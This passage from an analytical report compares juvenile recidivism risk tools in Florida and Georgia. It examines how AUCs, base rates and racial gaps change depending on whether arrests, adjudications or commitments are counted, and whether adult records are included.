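This comparison reflects both the quality of the tools and differences between the two places. To separate them, the researchers used Florida's records to estimate how the Solano tool would have scored the same boys. Its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.63, barely ahead of PACT. In Georgia, a similar test gave AUCs of 0.66 for the Solano tool and 0.64 for the state's own.

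The Solano tool sorted the Florida boys into more useful groups than PACT did, although the two tools' AUCs are nearly the same. PACT placed 66% of the boys at low risk, and 32% of that group had a new adjudication. The Solano tool placed 13% at low risk, of whom 21% had a new adjudication, and 56% at moderate risk, of whom 34% did. An agency that wanted to reduce supervision for the lowest-risk boys would learn more from the Solano tool.

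Five members of the study's advisory board disputed its conclusions. They preferred the AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, and argued that the study could not distinguish a poor tool from a good one that staff had used badly. They also said PACT should have had a single AUC for its combined score. Both sides had interests in the result, since Baird had helped create the Solano tools and three of the five critics had ties to tools or approaches in the study. The tests in Florida and Georgia are the best evidence on this dispute because they compare tools on the same people and the same outcome, and they show small differences in ranking.

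### One risk score and seven measures

Siennick and Pupo kept the tool and the people the same and changed only the measure of recidivism. They used records of 13,196 stays in residential placement in Florida that ended between July 2012 and June 2017. A young person with two stays counts twice, so this is an event-based sample. Staff had scored each case with a version of PACT, which assigns one of four risk levels. The level is based on a criminal history score of 0 to 31 and a social history score of 0 to 18, which covers topics such as school, friends and drug use.

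These are the seven measures that states use most. They differ in three ways, and some appear in more than one row of the table.

| What changes | Measures compared | Did the link with risk level change? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Referral; adjudication or conviction; commitment | Yes, it was strongest for referral |
| Window | Adjudication or conviction within six months, one year and two years | No significant change |
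| Adult records | Referral with and without adult arrests; adjudication with and without adult convictions | No significant change |

Siennick and Pupo used a logistic model like the one for Static-99R, with an intercept and a slope for each measure. They estimated all seven measures together so they could test whether the slopes differed. An agency that moves from a one-year to a two-year window could probably keep the tool's scoring and update only its expected rates. If it moved from adjudications to referrals, it would also have to re-estimate the slope.

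The base rate also depends heavily on which event is counted. Baird and colleagues give one-year rates for an earlier group, the 11,154 young people who left residential placements in Florida from July 2007.

| PACT level | New arrest | New adjudication or conviction | New commitment or adult prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.9% | 29.0% | 11.3% |
| Moderate | 54.7% | 39.6% | 18.7% |
| Moderate-high | 64.6% | 45.6% | 22.9% |
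| High | 68.8% | 49.1% | 26.0% |
| Everyone | 61.9% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Odds at high ÷ odds at low | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The base rate for arrest is nearly three times the rate for a return to custody. In this group, too, PACT distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk young people better when the outcome was arrest than when it was adjudication, although its developers had validated it on adjudications and convictions. A likely reason for the difference is that adjudication also depends on factors that have little to do with a young person's risk, such as whether a witness comes to court.

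The same order does not hold everywhere. In Georgia, the AUC of the state's tool was 0.63 for arrest, 0.64 for adjudication and 0.76 for commitment. Staff in Georgia use the tool to help decide whether to commit a young person, so a high score may help cause the outcome it predicts. Among young people who completed probation in Florida between 2012 and 2016, individual risk factors were also more strongly linked to commitment than to referral or adjudication.

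Siennick and Pupo suggest that a six-month window might save agencies money without weakening prediction, though they advise caution because few studies have tested such tools over different lengths of follow-up. A short window can, however, make risk levels look more alike. In a New York study that Baird and colleagues cite, the adjudication rates of moderate-risk and high-risk young people differed by 3.7 percentage points after 12 months and 5.9 after 24. Even if the odds ratio between two levels stays the same, the difference in percentage points usually grows as the base rate rises towards 50%.

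### Following young people into the adult system

An agency with only juvenile records cannot track people once they reach adulthood. In the Florida group above, 2,821 of the 11,154 were 18 or older at release, and another 3,159 were 17. Baird and colleagues had both juvenile and adult records, and found that 57.7% of the oldest group had a new arrest within a year.

If Florida had kept only juvenile records, and the oldest group's new arrests didn't appear in them, that group would seem never to reoffend, and the recorded arrest rate for everyone would fall from 62% to 47%. It would fall further because some of the 17-year-olds were first rearrested after turning 18. A developer who built a tool on these data might conclude that being 17 or 18 protects people from reoffending.

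Juvenile records miss more reoffending as the follow-up gets longer. If a girl leaves custody on her seventeenth birthday, a one-year follow-up ends as she turns 18. Any new offence in the second year would normally go to an adult court, so with juvenile records alone, her two-year result would almost always be the same as her one-year result.

Among young people who completed probation in Florida between 2012 and 2016, recidivism rates were similar with and without adult records. Siennick and Pupo's finding concerns the link between the risk score and recidivism, which can stay the same even if missing adult records lower the base rate.

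Custody rates are hard to compare across ages even when they include adult records. Of those who left placement at 14, 67.0% had a new arrest within a year and 40.8% returned to juvenile custody or went to adult prison. For those released at 18 or older, the arrest rate was 57.7%, but the custody rate was only 8.9%. The custody rate is probably lower for the older group partly because adult courts send people to prison less readily than juvenile courts send them back to a facility.

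### What police and courts add to each measure

A referral requires someone to notice an offence and report it. An arrest requires a police officer to identify a suspect and decide against a warning. An adjudication requires officials to bring the case to court and a judge to find enough evidence. Each outcome therefore depends on other people's decisions as well as the young person's behaviour.

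Later events, such as adjudication, are sometimes considered fairer measures than arrest because a court has checked the arrest. Court review can remove unsupported arrests, but it doesn't correct for unequal policing. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 young people on probation, and 500 in each commit an offence within a year. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 300 of its offenders and 200 in the second. Courts in both adjudicate 70% of those arrested. The arrest rates are 30% and 20%, and the adjudication rates are 21% and 14%. The difference falls from ten percentage points to seven, but the first neighbourhood's rate is still one and a half times the second's, although the same number of people offended in each.

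Now suppose police arrest 200 offenders in each neighbourhood, plus 100 innocent people in the first. If courts adjudicate 70% of the offenders and clear everyone else, the adjudication rate is 14% in both. Adjudication rates can therefore correct for mistaken arrests, but they do not count offenders whom police never caught.

### Racial gaps by outcome

Russell cites three pairs of base rates for Black and white young people. Two come from Baird and colleagues, who found new adjudications for 40.4% of Black and 33.8% of white young people in Florida, and for 33.0% and 19.9% in Virginia. The third pair, 41.1% and 28.4%, is for re-arrest within 12 months and comes from a dissertation on Virginia's own tool. Russell's paper labels both of these numbers "Black", but his conclusion that Black people have higher base rates implies that the lower one is for white young people.

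The gap between the two rates is similar in both Virginia pairs, at 13.1 percentage points for adjudication and 12.7 for arrest, but the ratio is larger for adjudication, at 1.7 against 1.4. The samples differ, and Baird and colleagues' sample covered less than a third of the state's probation cases, so comparing the pairs cannot show what happens between arrest and adjudication.

The Florida pair is less reliable because the table behind it contains an error. The table's three racial groups add up to 19,975 people, but 27,369 were on probation. If the table covers only the 20,621 boys, the published rates would require about 765 boys outside these groups to have a new adjudication, but there are only 646 such boys.

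Baird and colleagues' appendices give better evidence, because they report several outcomes for the same people and their counts add up. The next table covers Georgia's whole sample and the young people who left custody in Florida.

| New event within a year | Black | White | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida: arrest | 69.0% | 53.1% | 15.9 points | 1.3 | 2.0 |
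| Florida: adjudication or conviction | 49.9% | 37.9% | 12.0 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Florida: commitment or prison | 26.5% | 17.6% | 8.9 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Georgia: arrest | 44.2% | 29.9% | 14.3 points | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Georgia: adjudication | 36.5% | 23.4% | 13.1 points | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Georgia: commitment | 5.1% | 1.2% | 3.9 points | 4.1 | 4.3 |

In both states, the racial gap narrows in percentage points at later stages, partly because fewer people of either race reach them, but it widens as a ratio of rates. When two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the equation from the COMPAS dispute implies that the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of the outcome. Measured by the ratio of odds, the gap in Florida is smaller for adjudication than for arrest, while the gap in Georgia hardly changes until commitment.

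The counts also show roughly where the gaps arise, assuming everyone with a later event also had the earlier ones within the year. In Florida, 72% of Black and 71% of white young people with a new arrest also had a new adjudication or conviction. In Georgia, the shares were 82% and 78%. If police had often arrested Black young people without good evidence and courts had corrected this, their share should have been lower than that of white young people. The figures fit a real difference in offending, unequal detection or both, but they are not conclusive, because someone with several arrests has more chances of an adjudication.

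Commitment widens the gap between Black and white young people further. In Florida, among those with a new adjudication or conviction, 53% of Black and 46% of white young people went on to commitment or prison. In Georgia, the shares were 14% and 5%. Differences in risk level do not fully explain the Georgia gap. Among low-risk young people in Georgia with a new adjudication, 8% of those who were Black and 3% of those who were white had a new commitment. At medium risk, the shares were 17% and 8%. The white percentages are based on only 14 and 12 commitments, and risk levels do not account for how serious the new offence was.

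Which group has the higher base rate can depend on whether an evaluator counts arrests or adjudications and convictions. Among young people leaving custody in Florida, Hispanic young people had a higher arrest rate than white young people (58.1% against 53.1%) but a slightly lower rate of adjudication or conviction (36.5% against 37.9%). Police may have arrested Hispanic young people on weaker evidence, or courts may have treated their cases more leniently.

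PACT's labels have a problem whichever event is counted, because Black young people it rated low risk had higher rates than white young people it rated moderate risk. The rates were 51.5% against 46.5% for arrest, 34.5% against 32.9% for adjudication or conviction, and 15.2% against 14.1% for commitment or prison.
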